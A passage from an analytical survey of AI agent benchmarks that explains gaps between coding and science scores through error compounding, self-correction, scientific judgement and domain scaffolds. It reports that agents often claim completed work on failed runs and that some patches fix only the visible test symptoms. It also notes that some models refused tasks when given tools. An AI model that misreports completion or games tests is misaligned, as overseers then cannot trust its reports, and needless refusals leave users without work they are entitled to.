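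Task length alone can't explain why Astra and Opus 5 score similarly on coding but far apart on science, though, because coding tasks also take many steps. Under the formula, the logarithm of a model's success rate is $k \ln p$, so the ratio between two models' logarithms stays the same however long the tasks are. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scores 30.0% and Astra scores 68.1%. The ratio of their logarithms is 3.1, which means that Opus 5 would make about three times as many fatal errors per decision as Astra. If the ratio were the same on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 scores 52.6%, Astra would score about 81%, but it scores 57.9%.

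An older pair of models shows the same pattern within science. On the easiest level of *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, GPT-5 scores 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 57.4%. On the hardest level, GPT-5 drops to 34.6%. The formula predicts about 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model scores 20.3%.

These calculations are rough because every benchmark mixes tasks of different lengths and difficulties, but the mismatch for Astra and Opus 5 is large. Either screening tasks against Opus 5 produced much of the gap between the two models, or scientific work changes their error rates by different amounts.

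### Errors that tests reveal

Coding and science differ in how often an agent notices its mistakes. Let $e$ be the probability of an error at each decision, and $r$ the probability that the agent notices the error and repairs it in time. Each decision then leaves an unrepaired error with probability $e(1-r)$, and the agent completes a task of $k$ decisions with probability $(1-e(1-r))^k$.

Suppose two agents both err on 5% of decisions, in tasks with thirty decisions. In coding tasks, tests reveal 90% of the errors, and both agents fix all of those. That leaves an error rate of 0.5%, and each agent completes about 86% of the tasks. In scientific tasks without tests, the agents have to find their own errors. One repairs 80% of them and the other 40%, which leaves error rates of 1% and 3%, so they complete 74% and 40% of the tasks.

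In this example, the agents tie in coding but score 34 points apart in science only because one is better at correcting itself without external tests. The numbers are illustrative and show only that this mechanism could produce such a pattern. The exact tie in coding also assumes that the agents never catch an error that the tests miss. If each agent applies its own checks to those errors too, the coding scores become 97% and 91%, a six-point gap that is still far smaller than the one in science.

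Agents find errors more easily when they get an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that sabotages an agent's tools. Some faults return an error message, while others return a plausible wrong value, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind in which agents flagged 91% of the explicit errors and 59% of the plausible wrong values. A bad cutoff in SpatialBench's kidney task also produces no error message.

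Evidence of a mistake can also arrive too late. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines failures of agents that operate ordinary computer applications. In 361 of the 602 failures where the error eventually became visible, it was not visible until the last step.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well agents repair their mistakes in real work. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. After a mistake, agents still solved the task 72% of the time on SWE-bench and related benchmarks, but only 19% of the time on Terminal-Bench. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test exposes a mistake in a repository and a passing test confirms the fix. On BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, agents tended to miss their mistakes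 and fail to recover from them. That result rests on only 102 runs, and they treat the comparison between fields as provisional.

These results support the idea that tests help agents recover from their errors. But coding scores already include Terminal-Bench, where agents get little help in finding their errors. A model that is much worse at correcting its own errors without help should lose points there too, yet Opus 5 is close to Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The explanation is more plausible if finding an error in a scientific analysis takes knowledge that terminal tasks don't require.

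### Workflows that are almost complete

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows, with one run per task. In one workflow, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells spreading into a gap. It has to measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare two groups statistically, and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A grader scores the whole submission from 0 to 100, and passing requires at least 99.9. The team works at Apodex, which also uses these tasks to evaluate its own model in *Apodex 1.1* (2026). That model passed 12.4% of them at best.

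GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 87.9, and tied with Grok 4.6 for the highest pass rate, 20.6%. Compounding could explain why the pass rate is so much lower than the average score. If every workflow had twelve equally weighted requirements and Sol met each one independently 87.9% of the time, it would pass about 21% of the workflows. But twelve was chosen to fit these two scores, so the match is little evidence that compounding caused the gap.

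The results by field are a better test of the assumption that requirements are independent, and they fit it poorly. The best average score on the six electrochemistry tasks was 94.9. With twelve independent requirements per task, that average would give a pass rate of about 53%, but no agent passed any of the six. The results would make more sense if each task had one requirement that every agent missed. If that requirement were worth five points, an agent could average as much as 95 without passing any task.

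Submissions might lose points on a requirement because it is hard, or the grading might be wrong. When a requirement calls for judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol grades it three times and the grader averages the results. If one of the three grades gave no credit for a requirement worth three points, an otherwise perfect submission would score 99 and fail. Among failed submissions, 85% in electrochemistry lost points on judged requirements, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry, where Grok 4.6 passed 60% of the tasks.

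All-or-nothing grading enlarges some differences between models. Average scores on FrontierChallenge range from 67.5 to 87.9, a factor of 1.3, while pass rates range from 3.1% to 20.6%, a factor of almost seven. All-or-nothing grading also hides some differences. In molecular dynamics, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 93.7 and Sol 88.9, but each passed 38% of the tasks. In electrochemistry, every model had a pass rate of zero, so pass rates show no difference between them. Average scores can also mislead, because a submission can earn points for its files, format and figures even if its main result is wrong.

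The final messages give some idea of how many errors the agents missed. Of the 849 Claude Code runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended by claiming that the work was complete, as did 90.1% of the runs that passed. About one in seven of the runs that claimed completion had passed. A claim of completion doesn't prove that the agent missed an error, since it may have noticed the error and not reported it.

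Errors that produce a message seem to do much less damage. Agents hit at least one tool error in 94.2% of passing runs and 80.7% of failing runs, so they often recover from errors they can see.

Su and colleagues also had language models rate how well each agent corrected itself. Opus 5 received the highest rating, 3.65, compared with 3.34 for Grok 4.6. But Opus 5 passed 17 tasks and Grok 4.6 passed 20, a difference that could easily be chance. FrontierChallenge shows that many submissions fall just short of complete, but it does not show that self-correction explains the differences between the best models.

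### Errors come in clusters

In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The compounding formula leaves out this effect because it treats every decision as independent.

Because of this clustering, the formula greatly underestimates the share of runs without a mistake when $p$ comes from a count of all wrong steps. In the software runs, 4.3% of steps were wrong and the average run had 30 steps. If errors were independent, about 27% of thirty-step runs would have no mistakes, but 54% of the actual runs had none. On Terminal-Bench, the formula predicts 3%, but the actual share was 55%. Some of the difference arises because runs vary in length, and some because errors are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

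Having its own earlier mistakes in context may make an agent's errors cluster more. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns, the model made more errors in later turns. The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before they answer, so it may matter less for current agents.

An error doesn't always make a run fail. Annotators marked a mistake in 44% of the software runs that solved their task. Of the 2,518 runs, 588 failed even though the annotators could find no single decisive mistake, so counting wrong steps doesn't explain those failures.

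Agents can also go back and fix an error many steps later. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the agent hit an error and then fixed it in 39 to 44% of successful runs on 36 terminal tasks. Weak models do this much less reliably. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps, as judged by another language model.

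Wang, Wen and colleagues model late repair by treating each run as clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run picks up an error with probability 3% at each step. A contaminated run fails for good with probability 5% at each step, unless the agent repairs the error first. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how slow repair can still save many runs when an error takes time to do damage.

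Because agents can backtrack, $k$ has to be the number of decisions a task requires, which may be much smaller than the number of steps an agent takes. Allowing more steps can even raise the success rate. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200.

A single difficult step can also produce a large gap without any compounding. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) tests language models on simulated robot tasks and scores each stage. Astra and Sol both succeed on 66.7% of the stages that involve moving an object. On stages that involve a mechanism, such as a door or drawer, Astra succeeds 94.1% of the time, while the other leading agents succeed between 7.1% and 37.5% of the time. If every task contained one mechanism, Astra would lead by a wide margin even on short tasks. A scientific task could work the same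 way if success depended on one choice of method.

### Telling the explanations apart

One way to test for compounding is to plot success against task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this, measuring length by the time people need for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per minute fits the results fairly well, as the compounding formula would predict. He abandoned the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls as a task continues.

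*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success rate against task length can't show whether an agent's risk of error changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time per decision on half the tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 39% of tasks that require thirty correct decisions. If the risk per decision were the same across all tasks, that figure would imply 15% at sixty decisions, but the agent completes 27%. The risk seems to fall only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, and it stays constant within each task.

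Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The risk seemed to rise for five leading models in the older of two data releases, but that conclusion depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. To address this, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built tasks of this kind in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by inserting extra steps that no solver could skip. As the tasks got longer, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions made up a growing share of failures. A single value of $p$ therefore can't describe a model at every length, though these tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and robots rather than science.

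Full trajectories from repeated runs of two models with similar coding scores would show where each model first goes wrong and whether it recovers. If one hard step causes the gap between them, the weaker model should fail mostly at that step, and giving it the correct result there should close most of the gap. If small errors are compounding, its failures should be spread across the task, and correcting any one error should help only a little.

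Researchers could test self-correction directly by giving both models the same half-finished analysis with the same planted mistake. Only some runs would include a test that exposes the mistake. If unaided self-correction explains the models' gap on scientific tasks, they should fix the mistake about equally often with the test and at clearly different rates without it.

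## Scientific judgement that coding tests do not measure

A research agent can write code that works as intended and still fail because its analysis answers a different question from the one the scientist asked.

LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* describes a clear case from the 159-task version of SpatialBench. The data come from nerve tissue of eight human donors, three female and five male. The instrument divides the tissue into small spots and measures how accessible the DNA around each gene is in each spot. The agent has to test 24,919 genes and report what percentage differ between the sexes. An analyst who compares the donors gets about 1.2%, or roughly 300 genes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered 93.876% in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 answered between 92% and 94%.

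The agents treated about 10,000 spots as independent observations. Spots from the same donor resemble one another, so a comparison between the sexes has only eight independent observations. Treating the spots as independent makes the standard error up to 35 times too small, so almost any chance difference between the donors looks like an effect of sex. Counting three attempts at one benchmark task as separate trials is the same mistake on a smaller scale.

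The statistical test ran without an error message, but the result was a sign of a problem, since sex can't plausibly affect 93% of genes. A second task used ten housekeeping genes, which every kind of cell needs and which should not differ between the sexes. The four models reported differences in nine or ten of them.

### Habits from another technology

Some of this judgement is knowing which settings suit which instrument. SpatialBench covers five spatial technologies and seven kinds of analysis step. Workman and colleagues built the original 146 tasks with scientists and instrument makers, and ran seven models in the same simple scaffold. The last column of the table below gives the median cutoff each model used to discard cells with too few detected genes.

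| Model | All tasks | Quality-control tasks | Median gene cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 21.7% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 10.0% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 10.0% | 200 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% | 11.7% | 200 |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.7% | 13.3% | 200 |
| Grok 4 | 22.8% | 10.0% | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1% | 16.7% | 100 |

For some of these technologies, a reasonable cutoff is between 5 and 20 genes. A cutoff of 200 is a habit from experiments that take the tissue apart and can detect thousands of genes in each cell. One SpatialBench dataset covers only 374 genes, so a cell would pass a cutoff of 200 only if the instrument had detected more than half of them in that cell.

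Opus 4.5 has the best pass rate on quality control tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the next lowest gene cutoff, comes second on these tasks despite being last overall. This suggests that the cutoff matters, but each model made only 60 attempts. Opus 4.5 succeeded 13 times and GPT-5.2 six times, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. A sensible gene cutoff is also far from enough to pass these tasks, since Opus 4.5 failed 47 times. Several of them involve other measurements, such as counts of DNA fragments, that a gene cutoff does not affect.

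Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have fairly close coding scores, so comparing them gives some idea of how large a gap calibration could cause. Over all 438 attempts, Opus 4.5 succeeded 19 more times than GPT-5.2, and quality control accounts for seven of the 19. Even if the cutoff explained all seven, it would account for only about a third of the gap. The whole gap is 0.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

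The link between the habit and the wrong answer is clearer in a task from the later version. The agent calculates how closely two genes, *Mbp* and *Plp1*, vary together in the cells that make myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The expected correlation is about 0.31, but GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 returned about −0.16 in every run. They had divided each cell's counts by that cell's total, which is a standard step for data on thousands of genes, but this dataset has only 374, and a few myelin genes make up much of the total.

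Suppose one cell has 100 molecules of *Mbp*, 50 of *Plp1* and 50 of everything else, and another has 300, 80 and 50. Both genes are higher in the second cell, but as a share of the total, *Mbp* rises from 50% to 70% while *Plp1* falls from 25% to 19%. Dividing by the total is alone enough to turn a positive relationship into a negative one. GPT-5.4 avoided this division in two of its three runs and passed both.

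GPT-5.5 took about half as long as GPT-5.4 on SpatialBench but was only slightly more accurate (57.6% compared with 57.4%). Opus 4.7 scored 52.4%, slightly less than Opus 4.6 at 52.8%. LatchBio concludes that general improvements in reasoning probably won't fix these errors and that models need training on particular technologies, but two pairs of models are limited evidence for that forecast.

Models also differed in how much they gained from the results of earlier analysis steps, which have their own section in SpatialBench's data files. Opus 4.5 opened this section in 34.0% of runs and passed 56.6% of those, compared with 30.7% of its other runs. The GPT models opened it half as often. The two Grok models opened it in about 26% of runs, but their pass rates were only four to six percentage points higher when they did.

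Workman and colleagues infer that finding a stored result doesn't help a model that fails to see its relevance. They may be right, but the runs they compare involve different tasks. Opus 4.5 may have opened the section mostly on easier tasks, or on tasks where the section contained something useful. Rerunning the same tasks without the stored results would show how much each model gains from them.

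### Changing the analysis after a warning sign

When the data contradict the original plan, an agent needs more than the right defaults. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests how agents handle such cases in 129 problems from genetics and neighbouring fields. Each problem comes with data files and a short prompt that names the quantity to estimate but not the method. The agent faces between 3 and 13 decision points per problem, with a median of six, which Li and Ho define as forks where a plausible wrong choice leads to a substantially different answer.

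All the data are simulated, so Li and Ho know how the data were generated and can work out the right answer. They check that nearby reasonable cutoffs lead to the same grade and that plausible but wrong analyses miss the right answer by a clear margin. An agent should therefore not fail merely for choosing a different reasonable cutoff, which could happen in SpatialBench's kidney task.

One published problem concerns screening for a recessive disease, which a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty copy of a gene called *DRX1*. The agent must estimate the chance that a person of African ancestry who tested negative is still a carrier, and then the risk that a child conceived with a partner from a given list would have the disease. It receives five tables covering the screened adults, the possible partners, control samples with known results, the parts of the gene that the test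 examines, and the raw measurements.

The agent first has to decide who is a carrier. Some carriers lack a piece of the gene, but a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere can produce a signal that looks like this deletion. Some people also have two markers on the same copy of the gene, which should count once. Code that counts every positive signal as a carrier will run without errors but report too many carriers.

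Next, the agent uses the controls to estimate how often the test misses a carrier. If a fraction $c$ of people are carriers, the test detects a fraction $s$ of them, and a fraction $f$ of non-carriers test positive, then the risk that remains after a negative test is

$$\frac{c(1-s)}{c(1-s)+(1-c)(1-f)}$$

The risk that someone who tests negative is still a carrier depends heavily on $s$, the share of carriers the test detects. If 10% of people are carriers and the test gives no false positives, that risk is 0.6% when the test detects 95% of carriers and 3.2% when it detects 70%. In the *DRX1* data, the test often misses the deletion in people of African ancestry. An agent that calculates one detection rate for everybody will therefore underestimate the risk for people of African ancestry who test negative.

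Finally, the agent needs the carrier frequency among the partners. Only some partners have test results, and those who do aren't representative of the whole list, so the agent has to correct for this. It then multiplies the first person's remaining risk by the partners' carrier frequency and by one quarter to get the risk for a child. The correct values are 3.96% for the person and 0.277% for the child, which implies that about 28% of the partners are carriers. None of the steps needs difficult code, and taking a shortcut doesn't produce an error message.

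The table shows results for four models that also have scores on the two Terminal-Bench tests.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (coding) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 8.6% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 3.3% | 16.5% |

Sol leads Opus 4.8 by 12.7 points on GeneBench-Pro, or 3.1 standard errors, but Sol is also much better at coding. Terra and Opus 4.8 score about the same on this coding benchmark. Terra leads Opus 4.8 by 7.3 points on GeneBench-Pro, or 1.9 standard errors, while Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Terra's advantage is real, it applies to this kind of statistical analysis rather than to science in general.

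The benchmark calls for caution because Li and Ho work at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), the company used its own frontier GPT models to evaluate the problems during development and make them harder. OpenAI expected this to put GPT models at a disadvantage, and screening tasks against a model usually lowers its score. But the process could also help GPT models, because Li and Ho repeatedly read the models' attempts and revised the problems, so the prompts may be clearest where a GPT model had misunderstood them.

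Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems and found ambiguities of this kind. OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) describes a problem in which the agent uses a simulated registry of 2,400 cancer cases to decide whether to recommend a drug that inhibits TXR1. The drug is meant for tumours in which a DNA rearrangement has activated TXR1. A reviewer noted that the agent's materials didn't make this clear, so an agent could have counted tumours that only had many copies of the gene. Li and Ho then made the prompt explicit. Sol scores 34.1% on the 47 problems without outside review and 25.7% on the reviewed ones, so undetected faults in the unreviewed problems don't seem to explain its low score.

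Li and Ho compared selected runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 12.0%, with runs by Sol. They report that both models usually noticed the relevant warning sign, but Sol more often changed the rest of its analysis because of it. In one problem, the instrument estimates the amount of a protein from six of its fragments, two of which respond to a gene variant differently from the others. GPT-5.5 corrected for other faults in the measurements and then averaged all six fragments, while Sol compared the fragments, excluded those two and averaged the other four.

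This evidence that models notice problems without acting on them is thin. It comes from the models' own summaries of selected runs, and Li and Ho don't count how often each kind of failure occurred. In the protein example, GPT-5.5's published summary doesn't mention the two odd fragments, so the model may never have noticed them. One outside reviewer, the data scientist Lex Flagel, had the impression that most agents failed because they weren't careful enough about irregularities in the data.

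The pattern of failures suggests that agents repeat the same wrong decision. Sol made about ten attempts at each problem and never succeeded on 45.7% of them. If every attempt had a 28.7% chance of success, Sol would fail all ten attempts on only about 3% of the problems. If the failures came from random slips that accumulate over a long task, agents would solve more of the problems at least some of the time, unless the problems differ enormously in difficulty.

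Better judgement of this kind doesn't seem to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI lists Astra at 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro and Sol at 32.3%, a gap of 4.8 points, or about one standard error if the margins resemble those of the earlier results. On the life science tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra leads Sol by 42 points. Reviewers had screened those tasks against Sol, which would enlarge the gap, but it is still far larger than the gap on GeneBench-Pro.

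### Repairs that pass only the visible tests

Researchers also test scientific judgement inside ordinary software work, where the agent has tests to guide it. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 tasks from 98 scientific software repositories in 20 fields. The agent receives the code, a problem description, some scientific background and a set of public tests. After it submits a patch, the grader also runs private tests that the agent has not seen.

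In one task, the agent has to repair software that treats two descriptions of the same crystal inconsistently. A crystal consists of a small unit repeated in every direction. Researchers can describe the same crystal with units of different shapes, and its energy must not depend on that choice. A patch could make the results agree for the two descriptions the agent sees but still give wrong energies for units of other shapes.

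The public score is the average share of public tests that the repaired code passes. The stricter measure, Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which the code passes every private test. Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest Pass@1, 47.90%, and its public score was 96.64%.

These two figures make the drop look larger than it is, because the public score gives partial credit and Pass@1 doesn't. With partial credit, Opus 5 scored 75.11% on the private tests. Going from public to private tests lowers the score by 21.5 points, and requiring every test to pass lowers it by another 27.2. The comparison is simpler for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose patches passed every public test on all 119 tasks but every private test on only 50.

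Xu and colleagues sorted the failures into four mechanisms. The table gives the counts for the three agents with the highest Pass@1.

| Failure mechanism | Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| Repair of the visible symptom only | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Incomplete repair, or a conflict with other parts of the software | 21 | 19 | 21 |
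| Scientific principle not extended to new cases | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| All four | 58 | 69 | 71 |

At least half of each agent's failures involve a wrong scientific concept or a principle applied too narrowly. About a third of all failures are ordinary engineering failures, either incomplete repairs or conflicts with other parts of the software. The line between these categories is a matter of judgement, because a programmer might call a principle applied too narrowly a missed edge case.

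Opus 5 solved nine more tasks than Sol. It had far fewer superficial repairs and fewer failures to generalise, but more errors in scientific concepts, and another four of its attempts failed for technical reasons. Pass@1 therefore doesn't rank the two models on scientific understanding. *DISCERN* (2026) tests agents on preparing data, checking analyses and proposing hypotheses. It also found that models can reach similar overall scores through different working styles, and that an agent can be strong in one part of research and weak in another.

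All eight agents did better on the 49 tasks that involve investigating an unexplained scientific discrepancy than on the 52 that involve repairing a known bug. Opus 5 solved 65.3% of the investigations and 38.5% of the repairs. This doesn't fit the idea that scientific reasoning is the hardest part, although the investigations may be easier in other ways. The benchmark also has no matching set of non-scientific repositories, so part of the drop between public and private tests could occur in any software.

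Xu and colleagues then tested models without scientific guidance on the 91 tasks where they could remove it and leave the code, tests and necessary background unchanged. The guidance consisted of equations, expected properties, expert diagnoses and suggested repair strategies. Without it, Sol's Pass@1 rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, while that of a weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 23.1% to 16.5%.

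Either difference could be due to chance. Sol solved 8 tasks only with guidance and 12 only without it. If guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. Flash's split was 9 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that guidance can supply a constraint that isn't visible in the code, but can also lead an agent to accept an explanation without checking it.

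The form of the task may matter more than its scientific content. OpenAI says that its models lead open models such as GLM 5.2 by much more on GeneBench-Pro than coding benchmarks would predict. GLM 5.2 scored 4.6% on GeneBench-Pro, about a sixth of Sol's score. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Science, where the tasks are also scientific but take the form of software repair. GLM 5.2 scored 31.9% and Sol scored 40.3%. Both results fit OpenAI's view that the open models are more specialised in coding.

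### Missing knowledge or poor tool use

An agent may choose the wrong analysis because it has not learned the right one, or because it has learned it but fails to apply it. More training in the field would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem for the strongest models. Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro rose from 3.7% with reasoning off to 28.7% at the highest reasoning setting. Extra reasoning time gives a model no new facts, so Sol must already have had much of the knowledge it needed, although longer reasoning can also help a model recall something it would otherwise have missed. On SWE-bench Science, Sol failed 62 of the 91 tasks even when it was given the scientific guidance.

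Poor tool use explains some failures of weaker models. On SpatialBench, the two Grok models made about seven formatting errors per run, and 119 of their runs failed after reaching the 100-step limit. They passed about 27% of their other runs, the same rate as GPT-5.1. Poor tool use may therefore explain why they scored below GPT-5.1, provided the runs that hit the limit weren't on unusually hard tasks. Formatting errors can't explain GPT-5.2's failures, because it made none. Tool use also depends on the scaffold, and Workman and colleagues found that changing the scaffold alone raised Opus 4.5's score considerably.

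Testing the same scientific content with and without code separates the two causes more directly. *Same Biology, Different Scores* does this with DISSECT, a set of nine tasks in biology and biosecurity that includes two matched pairs, each with one version that requires the agent to run code and one that doesn't. A model that fails both versions may lack the knowledge, while one that succeeds only without code has the knowledge but can't turn it into a working analysis.

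Some models scored almost perfectly without code and close to zero when they had to use it. The models' ranking could also reverse between the two versions. On tasks that depended mostly on reasoning, access to code tools sometimes worsened results. A low score on a biology benchmark can therefore come from a practical failure that better tools might fix. With only two pairs, the study can show that this happens but not how often.

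In the same study, some models refused a task when they had tools but answered the same content when they didn't. If a benchmark counts such a refusal as a wrong answer, that result reflects the model's safety policy rather than its scientific judgement. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its GeneBench-Pro results because they refuse most of the questions. Their scores would have been low however good their scientific judgement was.

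## What a scaffold built for the domain changes

A model that fails a scientific task because it can't retrieve the right data or doesn't know an instrument's quirks may pass in a better scaffold. Most of the science scores compared so far come from general coding scaffolds, so part of the gap between two models could reflect data access or instrument knowledge that a scaffold built for the domain would give both.

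### Tools, knowledge, workflow and checks

A domain-tailored scaffold can differ from a general one in four parts, and each part addresses a different kind of error.

| Part | Example | Error it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data access | A command that returns every matching record in a database | Incomplete or wrongly filtered data |
| Field knowledge in the instructions | A note that this instrument detects few genes per cell | A default setting borrowed from another technology |
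| Control of the workflow | A rule that the agent must plot the data before it picks a cutoff | Skipped steps, early stopping, endless retries |
| Checks on the result | A program that warns when a test treats spots as if they were donors | A believable but wrong number |

A good tool replaces several of the agent's decisions with one call to a tested program. An instruction is weaker because the model can misapply or ignore it. A check helps the agent notice a larger share of its errors in time to fix them, but doesn't change how often it makes them.

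Biomni, a scaffold for biology, relies mostly on the first part. DeepLearning.AI's *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes how Biomni's developers had a language model list the tools and databases used in 2,500 recent papers from 25 specialties. They filtered the list by hand to 150 tools and nearly 60 databases, then added about 100 software packages. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4 selects the relevant tools, writes a step-by-step plan and carries it out in code. The tools are specific to biology, but the planning routine would work in any field.

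*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), a study of financial tasks, suggests that validated solvers help agents more than written advice does. Giving agents packs of expert-written material raised their average score from 0.37 to 0.53. The gain was 0.28 in portfolio construction and 0.22 in risk management, where the packs contained validated solvers, but only 0.05 in the analysis of company fundamentals. The three areas also differ in other ways, and agents without packs already scored highest on company fundamentals.

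### Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds

SpatialBench provides the clearest comparison of a scaffold built for the domain with general ones. Workman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on all 146 tasks, three times each, in a slightly modified mini-SWE-agent, in Claude Code and in LatchBio's own scaffold.

| Type of task | Minimal scaffold | Claude Code | LatchBio's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 38.4% | 48.1% | 61.7% |
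| Quality control | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
| Cell typing (naming the kinds of cell) | 35.9% | 38.9% | 57.7% |
| Differential expression (finding genes that differ between groups) | 37.2% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Clustering (grouping similar cells) | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Dimensionality reduction (summarising many genes in a few numbers) | 51.1% | 62.2% | 75.6% |
| Normalization (making cells comparable) | 61.9% | 52.4% | 73.8% |
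| Spatial analysis | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

On this benchmark, moving from Claude Code to LatchBio's scaffold added 13.6 points, or 2.8 standard errors with tasks as the units. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code added only 3.0 points.

The two scaffold upgrades in the table help with different tasks. Clustering accounts for about 40% of the gain from the minimal scaffold to Claude Code. Quality control and cell typing account for about 60% of the gain from Claude Code to LatchBio's scaffold, though they make up only about 40% of the tasks. Workman and colleagues think better scaffolds mainly help with tasks that take many steps and intermediate programming. That fits the first upgrade better than the second, which brings large gains on tasks where an analyst needs to know the instrument and the tissue. Field knowledge in the scaffold's instructions could explain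 those gains, but there are only 20 quality control tasks, and the gain on them is 2.1 times its standard error.

Workman and colleagues didn't remove parts of the scaffold one at a time, so it's unclear from these scores whether the instructions, the tools or the checks produced the gain. They also set step and time limits within each of the three scaffolds, and these limits may have differed, so some of the gain may come from more computation.

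LatchBio wrote the benchmark and sells the scaffold that came first on it. In the original announcement, Workman and colleagues wrote that they had built the benchmark to measure and improve their own product, with tasks taken from their customers' work. A team that repeatedly adjusts a scaffold based on its score on a set of tasks will tend to fit it to those tasks, so the 61.7% may overstate how well the scaffold would do on new ones. The company's analysts may also have put the same conventions into the scaffold's instructions and the benchmark's answer key. Workman and colleagues acknowledged in the announcement that comparing LatchBio's system with a scaffold of about 100 lines was not like for like. The comparison with Claude Code is fairer in that respect, but it has the same conflict of interest.

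### A purpose-built scaffold that lost

A Princeton group that does not sell a scaffold found the opposite, with a model scoring lower in a scaffold built for the benchmark than in Claude Code. The group runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. HAL's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model at 42.2% (19 of 45 tasks) in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for this benchmark, and at 33.3% (15 tasks) in the group's generalist scaffold. Its page on *Claude Code* lists the same model at 77.8% (35 tasks).

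CORE-Agent's lead over the generalist scaffold is 0.9 standard errors, and Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent is 3.7. *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that the Princeton group found a few grading errors, corrected them by hand, and then declared the benchmark solved. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the group, writes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the team spent three days validating the result, which an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had brought to them.

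A scaffold built for a task therefore may not beat a good general one. This result is still consistent with SpatialBench. Reproducing a paper mostly involves installing software, fixing broken dependencies and running someone else's code, and Claude Code was made for that kind of work. CORE-Agent was built for a type of task rather than a scientific field, so it had less specialist knowledge to add.

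### A reliable route into a virus database

In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data access almost in isolation. Virologists often begin a study by downloading genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a US government website where they can filter records by host, country, date and other properties. Much of this filtering works only on the website, so an agent has to combine several programming interfaces and do the remaining filtering itself.

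The team wrote 120 queries about 40 pathogens, and each query has one to nine filters. One query is for the number of Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa from 2020 to 2025. An answer is correct only if it matches the count a person got from the website.

Agents made mundane mistakes. The interface returns long results in batches of up to 1,000 records, and some agents stopped before retrieving them all. In another query, three influenza sequences from Korea have an empty location field and list "Asia" as their region, so the country appears only in the virus name.

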